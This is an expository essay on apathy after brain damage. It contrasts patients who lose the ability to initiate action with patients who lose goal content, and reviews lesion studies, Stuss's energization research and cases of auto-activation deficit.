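# Loss of action initiation versus loss of goal content after brain damage

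## The question, and the steps from wanting something to doing it

In neurology, apathy is a lasting fall in what a person does of their own accord. It is common after stroke and head injury and in Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. *Rethinking apathy assessment in neurological disorders* (de Noreña-Martínez, Ríos-Lago and colleagues, 2026) links it to faster mental decline, poorer rehabilitation and earlier death. Many apathetic patients have also lost other abilities, but in a few, the damage leaves measured intelligence roughly unchanged. These patients can follow a conversation and solve a puzzle, yet they do almost nothing without a question, an order or some other external prompt. Their cases bear on whether a mind can be intelligent and have no goals.

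Ruth and Paul are hypothetical patients with brain damage. Ruth sits in the same armchair from breakfast until her husband comes home. If he mentions her sister's illness, she gets upset. If he mentions the garden, she says that the roses need cutting back and that she would like to do it, but she stays in the chair. When he hands her the shears and points to the bush by the gate, she prunes it properly and then stops. Paul sits in his chair for just as long. He can explain how to prune a rose, but he doesn't care whether the roses live or die, and news of his brother's illness doesn't affect him. When someone asks what he would like to do that afternoon, he has no answer because nothing appeals to him.

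A visitor would see little difference between Ruth and Paul, but Ruth still has goal content, meaning that she is disposed to pursue some things rather than others and cares about some outcomes more than others. She has lost initiation, the step at which a goal sets off an action or a train of thought without outside prompting. Her case is therefore no evidence against the view that intelligence always brings goals with it. Paul's case is harder to reconcile with that view, because he seems to have kept his ability to reason after he stopped caring. Anyone who uses brain damage to argue that intelligence and goals are independent needs patients like him.

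People like Ruth are easy to find in the clinical literature. Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens (2020), in *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, describe patients with adynamia, a lack of drive, who often talk about their plans and know what they want to do but cannot get started. Other patients are harder to place because they seem to resemble both Ruth and Paul. The same review describes people who start almost no thought or action on their own, revive when someone addresses them, and report indifference to their old interests.

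### The chain

Goal-directed behaviour is voluntary action that a person selects, starts and adjusts to achieve an outcome. The neurologists Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois, who wrote one of the two most influential accounts of apathy, adapted their model of how such behaviour comes about from one that Brown and Pluck published in 2000. A man phoning his daughter on her birthday is an ordinary example of such behaviour.

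The chain begins with determinants, the things that could move him to act. Some are internal, such as affection, a memory of last year's call or, for other actions, hunger. Others are external, such as the date on the calendar or a remark from his wife. These lead to an intention when he selects the call as his goal from the several ways he could spend the evening. Next he needs a plan, which is to find the number, wait until she is back from work, and keep the intention in mind until then. At six o'clock he has to get up and dial (initiation), and then complete the call (execution), which may mean dialling again if the line is busy. The last step is evaluation, in which he compares what happened with what he wanted. He uses the result to decide whether to stop or try again, and it also changes how much such a call will matter to him next year.

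De Waele, Cras and Crosiers (2022), in *Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*, summarize the model and conclude that interference with any of these processes could produce apathy. The daughter waiting by the phone cannot tell which process has failed. Her father may feel nothing about the day, may have lost track of his plan, or may be sitting beside the phone intending to pick it up.

The steps are not independent over time, because how a person evaluates an outcome affects what they want later. Someone who no longer enjoys good outcomes will gradually want less. In principle, a pure failure of initiation might also slowly weaken a person's goals, because someone who never starts anything has no outcomes to enjoy.

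### Two definitions of apathy

In *Differential diagnosis and classification of apathy* (1990), the psychiatrist Robert Marin gave the older standard definition of apathy as a loss of motivation not caused by lowered consciousness, cognitive impairment or emotional distress. His *Apathy: a neuropsychiatric syndrome* (1991) used those exclusions to distinguish apathy as a syndrome, in which the loss of motivation is primary, from apathy as a symptom of something else, as in a drowsy, demented or despairing patient.

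In *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*, Levy and Dubois (2006) define apathy as a quantitative reduction in voluntary, goal-directed behaviour. In practice, this means a drop from the person's own earlier level, which an observer can measure by counting how often the person leaves the house or begins a conversation. Palmisano and colleagues mention researchers who logged the everyday movements of brain-damaged patients for this purpose.

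Levy and Dubois had two reasons to drop "lack of motivation". First, motivation is an inner state, and scales built on Marin's definition mostly rely on questions about it. *Functional connectivity correlates of reduced goal-directed behaviors in behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia* objects that the answers reflect the subjective view of whoever gives them. Second, "lack of motivation" sounds like an explanation of why the patient does so little, and that explanation may be wrong. *Apathy in Frontotemporal Degeneration* argues that lack of motivation may not be the only mechanism and proposes at least three components of goal-directed behaviour that can fail: initiation, planning and motivation.

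The word "motivation" also makes it hard to distinguish wanting to do something from starting to do it, because it covers both. Palmisano and colleagues define motivation as the process that starts, regulates and maintains goal-directed behaviour. Ruth lacks motivation in that sense, though she has plenty in the everyday sense of wanting something.

The two definitions also differ on who counts as apathetic. Marin excluded cognitive impairment as a cause, whereas Levy and Dubois counted failures of executive function (planning, holding a plan in mind, switching to another) as a form of apathy (Dickson and Husain, 2022, *Are there distinct dimensions of apathy?*).

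A count can mislead because people do less for many reasons, including paralysis and a dull nursing home. Current diagnostic criteria, which Robert and colleagues published in 2018 and de Noreña-Martínez and colleagues reproduce, therefore keep the idea of a quantitative drop but exclude drops caused by physical disability, lowered consciousness, drugs or major changes in surroundings. The patient must show losses in at least two of three areas (behaviour and cognition, emotion, social interaction) for at least four weeks, and the losses must disrupt daily life. Ruth would qualify because she needs prompting to carry out tasks, which counts under behaviour and cognition, and seldom starts a conversation, which counts under social interaction. Paul would also qualify, through lost interest and flat emotion. A diagnosis of apathy therefore doesn't establish whether a patient still has goals.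 De Noreña-Martínez and colleagues accept this, writing that some of the mechanisms behind apathy are failures to turn intention into action, not disturbances of motivation.

### Apathy and depression

Someone who has stopped doing things may be depressed rather than apathetic. Depression and apathy both involve withdrawal and a loss of interest, and they often occur together. They differ mainly in how much the patient suffers. De Noreña-Martínez and colleagues write that depressed patients describe emotional pain and demoralisation, while apathetic patients often describe indifference or a lack of drive that does not distress them. They add that depression reduces enjoyment (liking), while apathy mostly weakens the impulse to pursue things (wanting). Treatment also differs, because the common antidepressants that act on serotonin do little for apathy in dementia and related disorders and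 may make it worse.

Older depression questionnaires include items such as "loss of interest", which guarantees some correlation with apathy. To avoid this, M. L. Levy (not Richard Levy), Cummings and colleagues (1998), in *Apathy Is Not Depression*, interviewed the caregivers of 154 patients with five degenerative brain diseases using a scale that leaves sadness out of its apathy questions and apathy out of its depression questions. The two scores had no significant correlation across the whole sample (r = –0.11). Of 22 patients with progressive supranuclear palsy, a disease that damages deep structures of the brain, 17 had apathy without depression. Of 40 patients with Parkinson's disease, 11 had depression without apathy and only 2 had apathy without depression.

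However, the researchers framed their hypotheses after collecting the data, and the two scores were correlated among the Parkinson's patients (r = 0.34). *Apathy: Why Care?* (van Reekum and colleagues, 2005) reviews a study of head injury in which 83% of the apathetic patients were also depressed. Still, hidden depression is a poor explanation for those 17 patients. For the question about intelligence, a more important result from the 1998 study is that apathy tended to be worse in patients with lower scores on a short cognitive test (r = –0.40), so an apathetic patient with an intact intellect is not typical.

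### What a dissociation can show

Supranuclear palsy and Parkinson's disease separate apathy from depression in opposite directions, a pattern that neuropsychologists value. In a dissociation, damage impairs one ability and spares another. A single dissociation is weak evidence that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain, because one task may just need more from the same part. Chater and Ganis (1991) give the example of running and walking. Many people can walk normally but hardly run, even though both use the same legs and lungs, because running requires more of them. Neuropsychologists are therefore interested in double dissociations, in which other damage has the reverse effect. Running and walking don't show this pattern, since nobody can run well but not walk.

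Ruth prunes only when her husband prompts her. This is a single dissociation, and acting unprompted may just be a harder use of the same ability as acting on request, as running is harder than walking. Showing that initiation and goal content are separable requires a double dissociation, with some patients who value things but do not start, and others who start readily although outcomes no longer matter to them. Paul, as described, is not an example of the second kind, because he sits still too. Even a full double dissociation would be compatible with the two abilities sharing almost all the same structures and differing in one small component each.

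### Frontal lobes, basal ganglia and the loops between them

Three parts of the frontal lobes, which lie behind the forehead, come up repeatedly in research on apathy. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side, supports planning. The orbital and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower and inner surfaces, is involved in valuing options and choosing among them. Damage to the superior medial frontal cortex, the upper inner surface, makes people slow to respond or unable to keep a response going.

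The basal ganglia, which include the caudate nucleus and the globus pallidus, lie deep beneath the cortex. Each frontal region sends signals to its own part of the basal ganglia. The signals then pass through the globus pallidus to the thalamus, a relay near the centre of the brain, and back to the frontal cortex. Several of these loops run side by side, some involved in movement and others in thought and emotion.

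This wiring explains why a small deep lesion can look like damage to the frontal lobes. Levy and Dubois propose that the basal ganglia amplify the relevant signal so that the frontal cortex can pick it out. When a lesion damages the output of the basal ganglia, the signal stays faint, and the cortex has trouble selecting an action, starting it or keeping it up. Van Reekum and colleagues pooled the available studies and found apathy in 41 of 68 patients (60%) with damage confined to the frontal lobes, and in 239 of 589 (41%) with disease or injury of the basal ganglia. The studies used different measures, so the difference between these rates means little, but apathy is common after either kind of damage.

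### Three forms

Levy and Dubois divide apathy according to which kind of processing has failed.

| Form | What fails | Where the damage tends to lie | Does prompting reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional-affective | Emotional and reward signals no longer guide behaviour | Orbital and ventromedial prefrontal cortex; the parts of the basal ganglia that serve emotion | Not reliably: a prompt may produce the act without restoring the concern |
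| Cognitive | The patient cannot make a plan, hold it in mind or change it | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex; upper part of the caudate nucleus | In part: the patient needs help with the steps as well as a push |
| Auto-activation deficit | Thoughts and actions do not start by themselves | Most often the globus pallidus on both sides | Largely, for as long as the prompting lasts |

Only the last entry in the right-hand column comes from Levy and Dubois's definition, which contrasts the loss of self-started thought and action with a relatively spared response to outside demands. The other two entries are inferences from what is missing. De Noreña-Martínez and colleagues similarly propose that improvement with cues suggests that drive survives and self-initiation has failed, while disengagement that persists even when a task requires very little suggests a disturbance of drive itself. They are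 right to present this only as a possibility. Even if Paul did not care about the roses, he might prune them if his wife handed him the shears, because her request would give him something to do. Prompted action shows that a patient can still act, but evidence about his goals has to come from elsewhere, such as what he chooses when both options are easy or how he reacts to bad news.

The neuropsychologist Donald Stuss and colleagues separated emotional, cognitive and behavioural apathy in 2000, and *A Goal Intervention Improves Language Fluency* treats Levy and Dubois's 2006 version as a slight modification of theirs. According to van Reekum and colleagues, Stuss's group also distrusted "motivation" because it is hard to define and assess, and made the lack of self-initiated action central to apathy. They added a "social apathy", which they attributed to a disturbed sense of self and of other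 people. Levy and Dubois kept the three main forms but renamed the behavioural one "auto-activation" apathy, after the process that fails. De Waele and colleagues observe that if apathy is by definition a drop in behaviour, then all of it is behavioural, and the word cannot single out one form.

It is uncertain how well real patients fit into these three groups. Dickson and Husain stress that the scheme is theoretical, based on lesion cases and cognitive neuroscience rather than a demonstration that the forms occur separately, and they find the evidence for a separate cognitive form especially weak. The anatomy is also unsettled. Van Reekum and colleagues cite one study of 16 patients in which apathy followed 62.5% of lateral frontal lesions and 12.5% of medial ones. In another study they cite, apathy affected five of seven patients with ventromedial damage on both sides but only three of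 14 with frontal damage elsewhere. The forms also overlap within a single person. De Waele and colleagues note that patients with lesions typical of auto-activation deficit have also shown reduced sensitivity to reward, so a patient whose scan fits Ruth's condition may no longer care about the roses.

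## Energization: starting a response and keeping it going

Initiation is the easiest step to study in a laboratory, because a psychologist can tell someone which button to press, show the signal and time the press. Donald Stuss and his colleagues in Toronto did this for years with people who had damage to different parts of the frontal lobes. They concluded that energization, their name for the process that starts a response and keeps it going, depends on the superior medial frontal cortex.

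### From routine action to three frontal processes

The group began from a model of action that Donald Norman and Tim Shallice published in 1986. In the model, a person has many schemas, which are learned routines such as filling a kettle or braking at a red light. Sights and sounds activate schemas directly. Several may become active at once, and they compete until one controls behaviour. Norman and Shallice called this process contention scheduling, and it is enough for most everyday actions. When a situation is new, or when the habitual response would be wrong, a supervisory attentional system adds activation to the schema that suits the person's purpose. For example, a driver who usually turns left at a junction on the way home needs this extra activation to go a different way to the chemist.

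The model didn't specify what the supervisory system consisted of. In 1995 Stuss, Shallice, Michael Alexander and Terence Picton set out to divide it into separate processes and look for each one in patients with damage in different parts of the brain. They started with tasks simple enough to involve few processes, then made them harder one step at a time. Screening and testing the patients took about five years, and the analysis took about another five.

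One physiological reason to expect an energizing process was that networks of neurons tend to fall quiet without input, as Golińska, Sawicki and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Anterior Attentional–Intentional System in Patients with Parkinson’s Disease*. If nothing in the surroundings activates a schema strongly enough, something else has to raise its activity and sustain it.

By 2011 the group had settled on three processes, which Stuss (2011), in *Functions of the Frontal Lobes*, ties to three regions.

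| Process | What it does | Damage that impairs it | Typical sign in a reaction-time task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energization | Starts a response and sustains it | Superior medial frontal cortex | Slow responses, especially after a long wait or in a hard task |
| Task setting | Links each stimulus to the right response when a task is new | Left lateral frontal cortex | Many errors at first, few after practice |
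| Monitoring | Checks performance and timing against what should happen | Right lateral frontal cortex | No speeding up as a stimulus becomes more likely |

Stuss concluded that the brain has no central executive, and that control comes from a number of general-purpose processes in different frontal regions. A symposium introduction from 2006, *Frontal injury impairments of fundamental processes lead to functional consequences*, describes energization as the only one of these processes that appears critical for every task in every context. Perhaps for that reason, Stuss did not regard it as an executive function in the strict sense, according to Vallesi (2012), in *Organization of Executive Functions*. The other processes depend on energization to run.

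Stuss did not count the regulation of emotion and behaviour among the three processes, and assigned it to a different area, the orbital and ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The model therefore separates the drive behind a response from the value of its outcome. Experimental evidence is needed to tell whether brain damage can impair one without the other.

### The tasks, and a way of finding the critical region

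The group's tests make up the ROtman-Baycrest Battery to Investigate Attention (ROBBIA), whose core is a short series of reaction-time tasks. In Simple Reaction Time, one letter appears repeatedly at irregular intervals, and the participant presses a button each time. In Choice Reaction Time, the participant presses one button for a target letter and another for any other letter. Prepare Reaction Time adds a warning signal to the choice task, one second before each letter in some blocks and three seconds before in others.

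Comparing these tasks is meant to isolate the processes. Slow presses in the simple task suggest weak energization, since the task requires almost nothing else. The effect of the irregular intervals reflects monitoring. The longer a person has waited, the more likely the letter is to appear at any moment, and healthy adults use this to respond faster after long waits. Vallesi reports that patients with right lateral damage did not speed up in this way. Errors, particularly early ones, reflect problems with task setting.

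To find out which part of the frontal lobes mattered for each result, the researchers first sorted patients into four groups by the location of their damage: left lateral, right lateral, superior medial and inferior medial. They then used a finer method called hot-spotting. For each small region, they compared patients who had damage to at least 25% of it with patients who had no damage there. If the patients with damage did worse on a task, the region was a "hot spot" for that task.

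The method is rough. In the task-switching study described below, the researchers tested regions that were damaged in as few as three patients. They counted a region as definitely involved if the one-tailed p value was below 0.05 and as possibly involved if it was below 0.1. They did not correct for testing many regions, so some would pass by chance. They limited this problem by looking for hot spots only where the four-group comparison had already found a difference. But a stroke or tumour usually damages several neighbouring regions, so a region can look critical only because it lies next to one that is.

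### Slow even when there is nothing to decide

Stuss, Binns, Murphy and Alexander reported an early test in 2002, in *Dissociations within the anterior attentional system*. They gave reaction-time tasks of increasing complexity to 25 patients with frontal damage, 11 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The six frontal patients with superior medial damage were slow even in the simple task, where one stimulus called for one response. The obvious explanation is that they were slow to start the response, since they had no rule to remember and no alternatives to choose between.

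On its own, however, the 2002 study is only suggestive. With just six patients in a group, one or two exceptionally slow people can shift the average. The superior medial patients also had the largest lesions in the study, and losing more brain tissue may slow people down wherever the damage is, so the size of the lesions may have mattered more than their location. The healthy participants had higher estimated intelligence than the patients, which could account for some of their speed, but it cannot explain why one group of frontal patients was slower than the others.

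In *Multiple frontal systems controlling response speed*, Stuss, Alexander and colleagues (2005) tested a larger sample of 38 frontal patients and 38 healthy controls. Superior medial damage was again associated with slow responses. The study also provided evidence about keeping a response ready, the other half of the definition of energization. When the warning came three seconds before the letter instead of one, everyone responded more slowly, but the superior medial patients slowed the most. Vallesi describes the result more strongly, writing that the warning did not help these patients at all. He adds that they slowed disproportionately when the wait between stimuli was six or seven seconds rather than three or four. Any readiness they could build up seems to have faded within a few seconds.

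Fluency tests show the same problem over a longer period. The examiner names a letter and the patient says as many words beginning with it as possible, usually for one minute. Everyone slows down as the easy words run out, but patients with superior medial damage slow down more after the first 15 seconds. Their early words show that they understood the instruction and can do the task. Patients with left frontal damage also do badly on the test. Vallesi attributes their difficulty to task setting, because searching by first letter is unusual and requires overriding the habit of searching by meaning. Since either problem can lower the total score, the examiner has to look at how the words are spread over the minute to tell which process has failed.

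### What switching between tasks added

Shallice, Stuss, Picton and colleagues (2008) report the fullest data in *Multiple effects of prefrontal lesions on task-switching*. They tested 41 patients with frontal lesions, ten of whom had superior medial damage, and 38 controls. A red circle appeared in one quarter of a square, and a written cue told participants to judge either whether it was in the upper or lower half, or whether it was on the left or right. Participants used the same two buttons for both judgements, so the correct button for a circle at the top right depended on the cue.

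In blocks where the judgement never changed, superior medial patients took 252 milliseconds (roughly 50%) longer than controls. In blocks where it changed unpredictably, the gap grew to 948 milliseconds when the cue came 1.5 seconds before the circle, and to 1,250 milliseconds when it came only 0.2 seconds before. The other three groups of frontal patients were about as fast as controls throughout.

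The superior medial patients also had a larger switch cost, which is the extra time a person needs when the judgement differs from the one on the previous trial. With the early cue, their switch cost was 433 milliseconds, against 128 for controls. Someone who is slow at everything will also be slow at switching, so this difference alone doesn't show that the region contains a mechanism for switching tasks. When Shallice and colleagues divided each switch cost by the overall reaction time, the superior medial group no longer differed significantly from the controls (p = 0.17). Ten patients are too few to rule out a modest extra difficulty with switching, but general slowness that grows with the difficulty of the task accounts for most of the pattern, and a shortage of energization would produce that kind of slowness.

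Shallice and colleagues suggest that any difficulty activates a system in the superior medial region, which then boosts the cortical areas that the task requires, possibly through the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus that releases noradrenaline across the cortex. On their account, after damage, a given input raises the activity of the right schema less than it should. The schema still wins the competition in most cases, but it takes longer.

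The study's 14 patients with damage to the inferior medial region, which includes the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes, had nearly the opposite problem. They responded at normal speed but made over five times as many errors as controls with the early cue and over three times as many with the late one. Shallice and colleagues propose that errors mattered less to these patients: "The subject cares less." If that is right, the study shows a double dissociation between starting a response and caring about its outcome.

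The errors are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Nobody measured how much the patients cared, and a person can press the wrong button for many other reasons. The inferior medial group did not make significantly more errors than the other frontal patients combined, partly because the superior medial group also tended to make errors. Slowness and errors were easier to separate between groups than within them. The three slowest people in the study, with average reaction times between 2.7 and 4.6 seconds, were all in the superior medial group, and they made 37, 14 and 6 errors.

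The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests. The 41 patients belonged to a series that Alexander and colleagues had already described in 2005, and the group drew eight papers from its testing programme. Finding the same slowness in several tasks shows that it is general, but does not replicate it in independent sets of patients. The nearest thing to an outside comparison gave a different result. Aron and colleagues (2004) tested 36 frontal patients on another version of task switching and found larger switch costs after lateral damage, mainly on the left. Shallice and colleagues believe that participants in the two studies used different strategies and that direct comparison is probably not useful. They may be right, but the localization then rests mostly on one group's patients.

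The patients' estimated IQs also do not show that their intelligence was intact. Shallice and colleagues admitted only people with an estimated IQ of at least 90, and the patients averaged 106, but the estimate came from a test of reading irregularly spelled words aloud. Clinicians like this test because the skill tends to survive brain damage, which makes it a better guide to intelligence before the injury than after it. The patients had still kept much of their intelligence, since they understood the instructions and mostly gave correct answers.

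### A starter of responses or a detector of conflict

Many researchers explain the same region's role differently. The superior medial frontal cortex includes the upper part of the anterior cingulate cortex, and according to an influential theory that Matthew Botvinick and colleagues set out in 2001, the anterior cingulate detects conflict between responses. The standard example is the Stroop task, in which a person sees the word "red" printed in green ink and has to name the ink colour, while reading the word would give a different answer. According to the theory, the anterior cingulate detects this conflict and signals the lateral frontal cortex, which then strengthens the response that fits the instructions.

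The lesion studies can show how initiation fails if superior medial damage weakens the drive behind responses, as one theory holds. But if the other theory is right and the damage removes a signal that two responses are competing, the patients' slowness has little to do with starting a response.

Task switching cannot settle the matter, because the participant has two rules active at once and on many trials they call for different buttons. A person without a conflict detector might therefore be slow and make more errors. Shallice and colleagues accept that they cannot exclude this explanation. Conflicting trials slowed their superior medial patients more than the other groups, although the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The patients' lesions were also too large to show whether the anterior cingulate or a neighbouring area was responsible.

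The simple reaction-time task separates the theories better. It has one stimulus and one response, so there is no conflict to detect, and losing a conflict detector should make no difference. The task still requires energization. The superior medial patients' slow responses on it therefore favour energization, as does their loss of speed over a longer warning interval, since a two-second wait adds no competing response. Conflict theorists could reply that large lesions damage two mechanisms, one for speed and one for conflict. That is possible, but it would mean that the region does more than detect conflict.

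Vallesi cites further evidence for this view. Activity in the anterior cingulate rises in well-practised tasks and after a night without sleep, when people have to keep going despite boredom or fatigue. In a 2007 experiment by Mansouri and colleagues, monkeys with anterior cingulate lesions still adjusted their behaviour after conflict, but monkeys with dorsolateral prefrontal lesions did not. If the anterior cingulate had to signal each conflict before the lateral cortex could respond, the first group should not have adjusted either.

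Vallesi's own brain-imaging study of the Stroop task, with Floden and Stuss, is harder to interpret. People who suffered more interference from the word showed more activity in the anterior cingulate and less in the left dorsolateral cortex. Vallesi argues that a region that successfully recruits the lateral cortex should not be most active in the people whose lateral cortex is least active. But a conflict detector would also be most active in people who experience the most conflict, so the link between anterior cingulate activity and poor performance fits both the energization and conflict accounts. Only the inverse relation between activity in the two regions counts against the conflict account, and it is a correlation across people, which doesn't show that one region failed to signal the other.

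Vallesi himself concluded in 2012 that researchers still needed experiments to separate the two accounts directly. There is reasonably good evidence that superior medial damage slows responses that involve no conflict. It is much less certain that energization is the region's only function, or that one mechanism explains every kind of slowness in these patients.

### The battery in Parkinson's disease

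Parkinson's disease offers a test of the theory outside the original group of patients. It depletes dopamine in the basal ganglia and so disturbs the loops that connect them with the frontal lobes, usually without a lesion in the cortex. Stuss and Alexander had described the slowness and apathy of Parkinson's disease as forms of energization deficit. If they were right, the disease should slow simple responses and make the benefit of a warning signal fade early, as superior medial damage does.

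Golińska and colleagues ran a pilot study in Gdańsk with 13 cognitively normal patients, 13 patients with mild cognitive impairment and 13 people without the disease. The patients took their usual medication. The groups' difference in overall speed narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). In follow-up comparisons, which the researchers presented as provisional, the patients with cognitive impairment were slower than the cognitively normal patients, who were about as fast as the people without the disease. The groups' average reaction times, in milliseconds, were as follows.

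| Group | Simple task | Choice, no warning | Choice, warning 1 second before | Choice, warning 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's, normal cognition | 453 | 734 | 650 | 724 |
| Parkinson's, mild cognitive impairment | 584 | 876 | 828 | 848 |
| No Parkinson's | 442 | 776 | 686 | 728 |

The patients with cognitive impairment were still somewhat faster with the three-second warning than with none. Golińska and colleagues inferred that these patients could sustain attention and were slow because of a delay in activating the motor system, a less specific problem than the one Stuss found after frontal damage.

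That inference depends on a gain of 28 milliseconds in a group whose members differed from one another by hundreds of milliseconds. By the same measure, the cognitively normal patients did worst. A one-second warning saved them 84 milliseconds and a three-second warning only 10, while the comparison group saved 90 and 48. The statistical test found no sign that the effect of the task differed between groups, so these gaps can't support a conclusion about group differences. The comparison group's results do show that healthy people also lose much of the benefit of a warning within three seconds, so a fading benefit counts as a deficit only when it fades unusually fast.

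A larger follow-up study, *Anterior attentional system efficacy in Parkinson's disease* (Golińska-Drobienko, Sawicki and colleagues, 2025), had 96 patients, including 12 with mild dementia, and 46 controls. Its analysis included the pilot data, so it extends the first study and is not an independent replication. This time, all three patient groups were slower than controls in the simple task, and those with dementia were slowest. With warnings, the cognitively normal patients did not differ significantly from controls, but those with mild impairment were slower.

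Golińska-Drobienko and colleagues interpret this inconsistently. In one place they report mild energization deficits in patients with cognitive impairment or dementia, in another a slight deficit at every cognitive level, and in a third they write that no deficit can be inferred. Part of the difficulty is that the time it takes to press a button includes the movement itself, which Parkinson's disease slows. A slow press in the simple task may therefore reflect a stiff hand as easily as a weak drive to respond.

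To get around this, they also looked for individuals with the pattern Stuss described, by subtracting each person's response time in the unwarned choice task from their time with a three-second warning. This removes much of a person's general slowness. The pattern appeared in 56% of patients with mild cognitive impairment, 41% of those with dementia, 29% of cognitively normal patients and 35% of healthy controls. Because it is so common in healthy people, it cannot be used to diagnose an energization deficit in an individual, even if it is informative about group averages.

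The two studies also did not test the link with apathy. Golińska and colleagues planned to measure apathy in the larger project, but the 2025 paper reports no apathy scores. Recruitment may also have made a link harder to find. Four of the 45 patients the researchers first approached refused for lack of motivation, and the most apathetic patients are presumably among the least likely to volunteer for two or three hours of testing. Golińska-Drobienko and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody has compared ROBBIA results with how people manage in daily life. It is therefore a plausible guess, but still only a guess, that a family's report that someone no longer starts anything and a laboratory finding that he takes an extra quarter of a second to press a button reflect the same problem at different scales.

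### The experimenter supplies the goal

In all these tasks, the experimenter decides what the participant should do. He chooses the letters, explains which button goes with which stimulus, asks for speed and starts each trial. Word production gives the patient the most freedom, because he has to keep finding words for a minute without a new prompt, but he is still carrying out a request. The tasks measure how strongly an assigned goal drives responses, but not whether the patient has goals of his own.

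Paul might press the button at normal speed because someone asked him to. Or he might be slow because he sees no reason to hurry, and his reaction times might then look much like those of a patient with poor energization. Ruth might respond as fast as a healthy person, since each letter on the screen is itself a prompt. Her trouble would then be starting without a prompt, which may or may not depend on the same function as energization. The experimenter never asks patients in these tasks what they would do if left to themselves.

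## Auto-activation deficit: acting and thinking only when prompted

The patients who most resemble Ruth have damage to the basal ganglia, usually on both sides. They may sit in one place all day, say when asked that they have been thinking of nothing, and then answer the next question sensibly. Neurologists call the condition auto-activation deficit, loss of psychic self-activation, psychic akinesia or athymhormia. Two French psychiatrists, Maurice Dide and Paul Guiraud, coined "athymhormia" from Greek words for mood and impulse in 1922 to describe certain patients with schizophrenia. "Auto-activation deficit" suggests that the patient cannot get started, whereas "athymhormia" suggests that he has lost feeling as well as drive.

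### The first cases

In *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981), the neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues in Paris described the first patient. He was a healthy young man until a wasp sting in 1968 led to brain damage. He developed involuntary movements, strong compulsions and a "mental vacuum", but his intellectual and emotional capacities were almost normal. Laplane's group suggested that he had lost a system that normally starts mental activity without outside prompting. In 1984 they described three patients with what they called "pure psychic akinesia". All three had normal intellect and damage on both sides of the brain, mainly in the globus pallidus.

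In the same year, Ali-Chérif and colleagues in Marseille reported three people with similar damage after carbon monoxide poisoning. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) recounts two incidents involving the youngest, a woman of 19. One morning her parents left her on a bench in the village square to rest before going home, and she was still there after sunset. Another time she lay down under a beach umbrella and stayed there as the shade moved away. Her parents returned and found her badly sunburnt.

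Michel Habib and Michel Poncet added two cases in 1988, both after small strokes that damaged the caudate nucleus on each side. A 64-year-old retired police officer stopped doing almost everything within two or three weeks. He made no plans, showed no concern for his family or his own condition, and never asked for food, even after more than a day without eating. A 60-year-old university professor used to start work at three in the morning and had enjoyed gardening, reading and good food. After his stroke, he sat silent and still in the clinic until the neurologist asked him something, and then gave a short, appropriate answer. He still did some of his teaching as a routine, but in seven years of follow-up he never began a conversation with his doctor.

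### What prompting restores

Ali-Chérif's group observed that their patients did not carry out even the simplest habits unless prompted. With enough prompting they performed correctly, but they tended to stop when the prompting stopped. In 2000, Engelborghs and colleagues described the same behaviour in a 58-year-old travelling salesman who had had strokes on both sides of the thalamus. He stayed in bed each morning until someone urged him to get up and dress. Once dressed, he went back to bed or sat in an armchair for the rest of the day.

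Action stops so easily that the problem cannot lie only in starting. *Drowning Mr. M* (Scientific American, 2005) describes a man with a tumour pressing on his basal ganglia who dived into his pool without being prompted, swam a few strokes, stopped and sank. He realised that he was drowning and knew that a few kicks would save him, but he pushed himself up only when he saw his daughter coming to rescue him. Afterwards he told his family that he just didn't want to swim anymore, which sounds more like a lost wish than a wish he could not carry out. His remark is weak evidence, because people are often poor at explaining their own inaction, but Ruth would not explain hers that way.

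Habib mentions that prompting sometimes fails altogether but doesn't give a rate. A weak prompt might fail for the same reason that a weak inner impulse does. A patient might also ignore a prompt because they don't care about the result, and the two cases would look the same to an observer.

Prompting also complicates the claim that these patients' intelligence is intact, because an intelligence test is a long series of prompts. Scientific American reports that the patients pass as long as the examiner keeps urging them on. Their scores show how well they think when someone else supplies each question.

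### Activity that needs no prompt

Some of these patients start one kind of activity by themselves. One of Laplane's early patients felt he absolutely had to count until he reached a multiple of nine, and another lay in bed counting the ceiling tiles. Patients who begin counting on their own have not lost all self-started thought. In *Obsessive-compulsive and other behavioural changes with bilateral basal ganglia lesions* (1989), Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues reported eight patients with inertia and preserved intellect. Some had compulsive routines, a few of which were highly elaborate. Neurologists no longer require compulsions for the diagnosis.

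*Disrupted auto-activation, dysexecutive and confabulating syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes another exception, a 78-year-old woman who had had a stroke. She hardly spoke and did nothing without strong encouragement, yet she volunteered false memories. For instance, her husband had been dead for 18 years, but she said he had not come with her because he disliked hospitals. Patients like these seem to no longer start purposeful activity on their own, though they still start some purposeless activity without help.

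### Reports of an empty mind

When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking during his long silences, the professor always said that he had had no ideas, no questions and no thoughts at all. If that was literally true, it would explain much of his inertia, since a person with no spontaneous thoughts will never think of something he would like to do.

It is hard to know whether to take such answers literally. Healthy people also report that their minds were blank, typically 5–20% of the time in experiments, according to *Where is my mind?* (Andrillon, Lutz and colleagues, 2025). The paper lists possible causes, including a lapse of attention, a failure to remember the last thought, a pause in inner speech and a complete absence of experience. It also notes the resemblance to auto-activation deficit, and the same ambiguity applies there. The neurologist asks his question after the silence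 is over, so the patient has to search his memory to answer, and a patient who rarely starts or sustains anything may not search for long.

Not all patients describe an empty mind. Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues (2013), in *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?*, studied 13 people with auto-activation deficit after damage to the striatum (the caudate nucleus and putamen) and the globus pallidus. Six had a complete mental blank while awake, one had a partial blank, and six had none.

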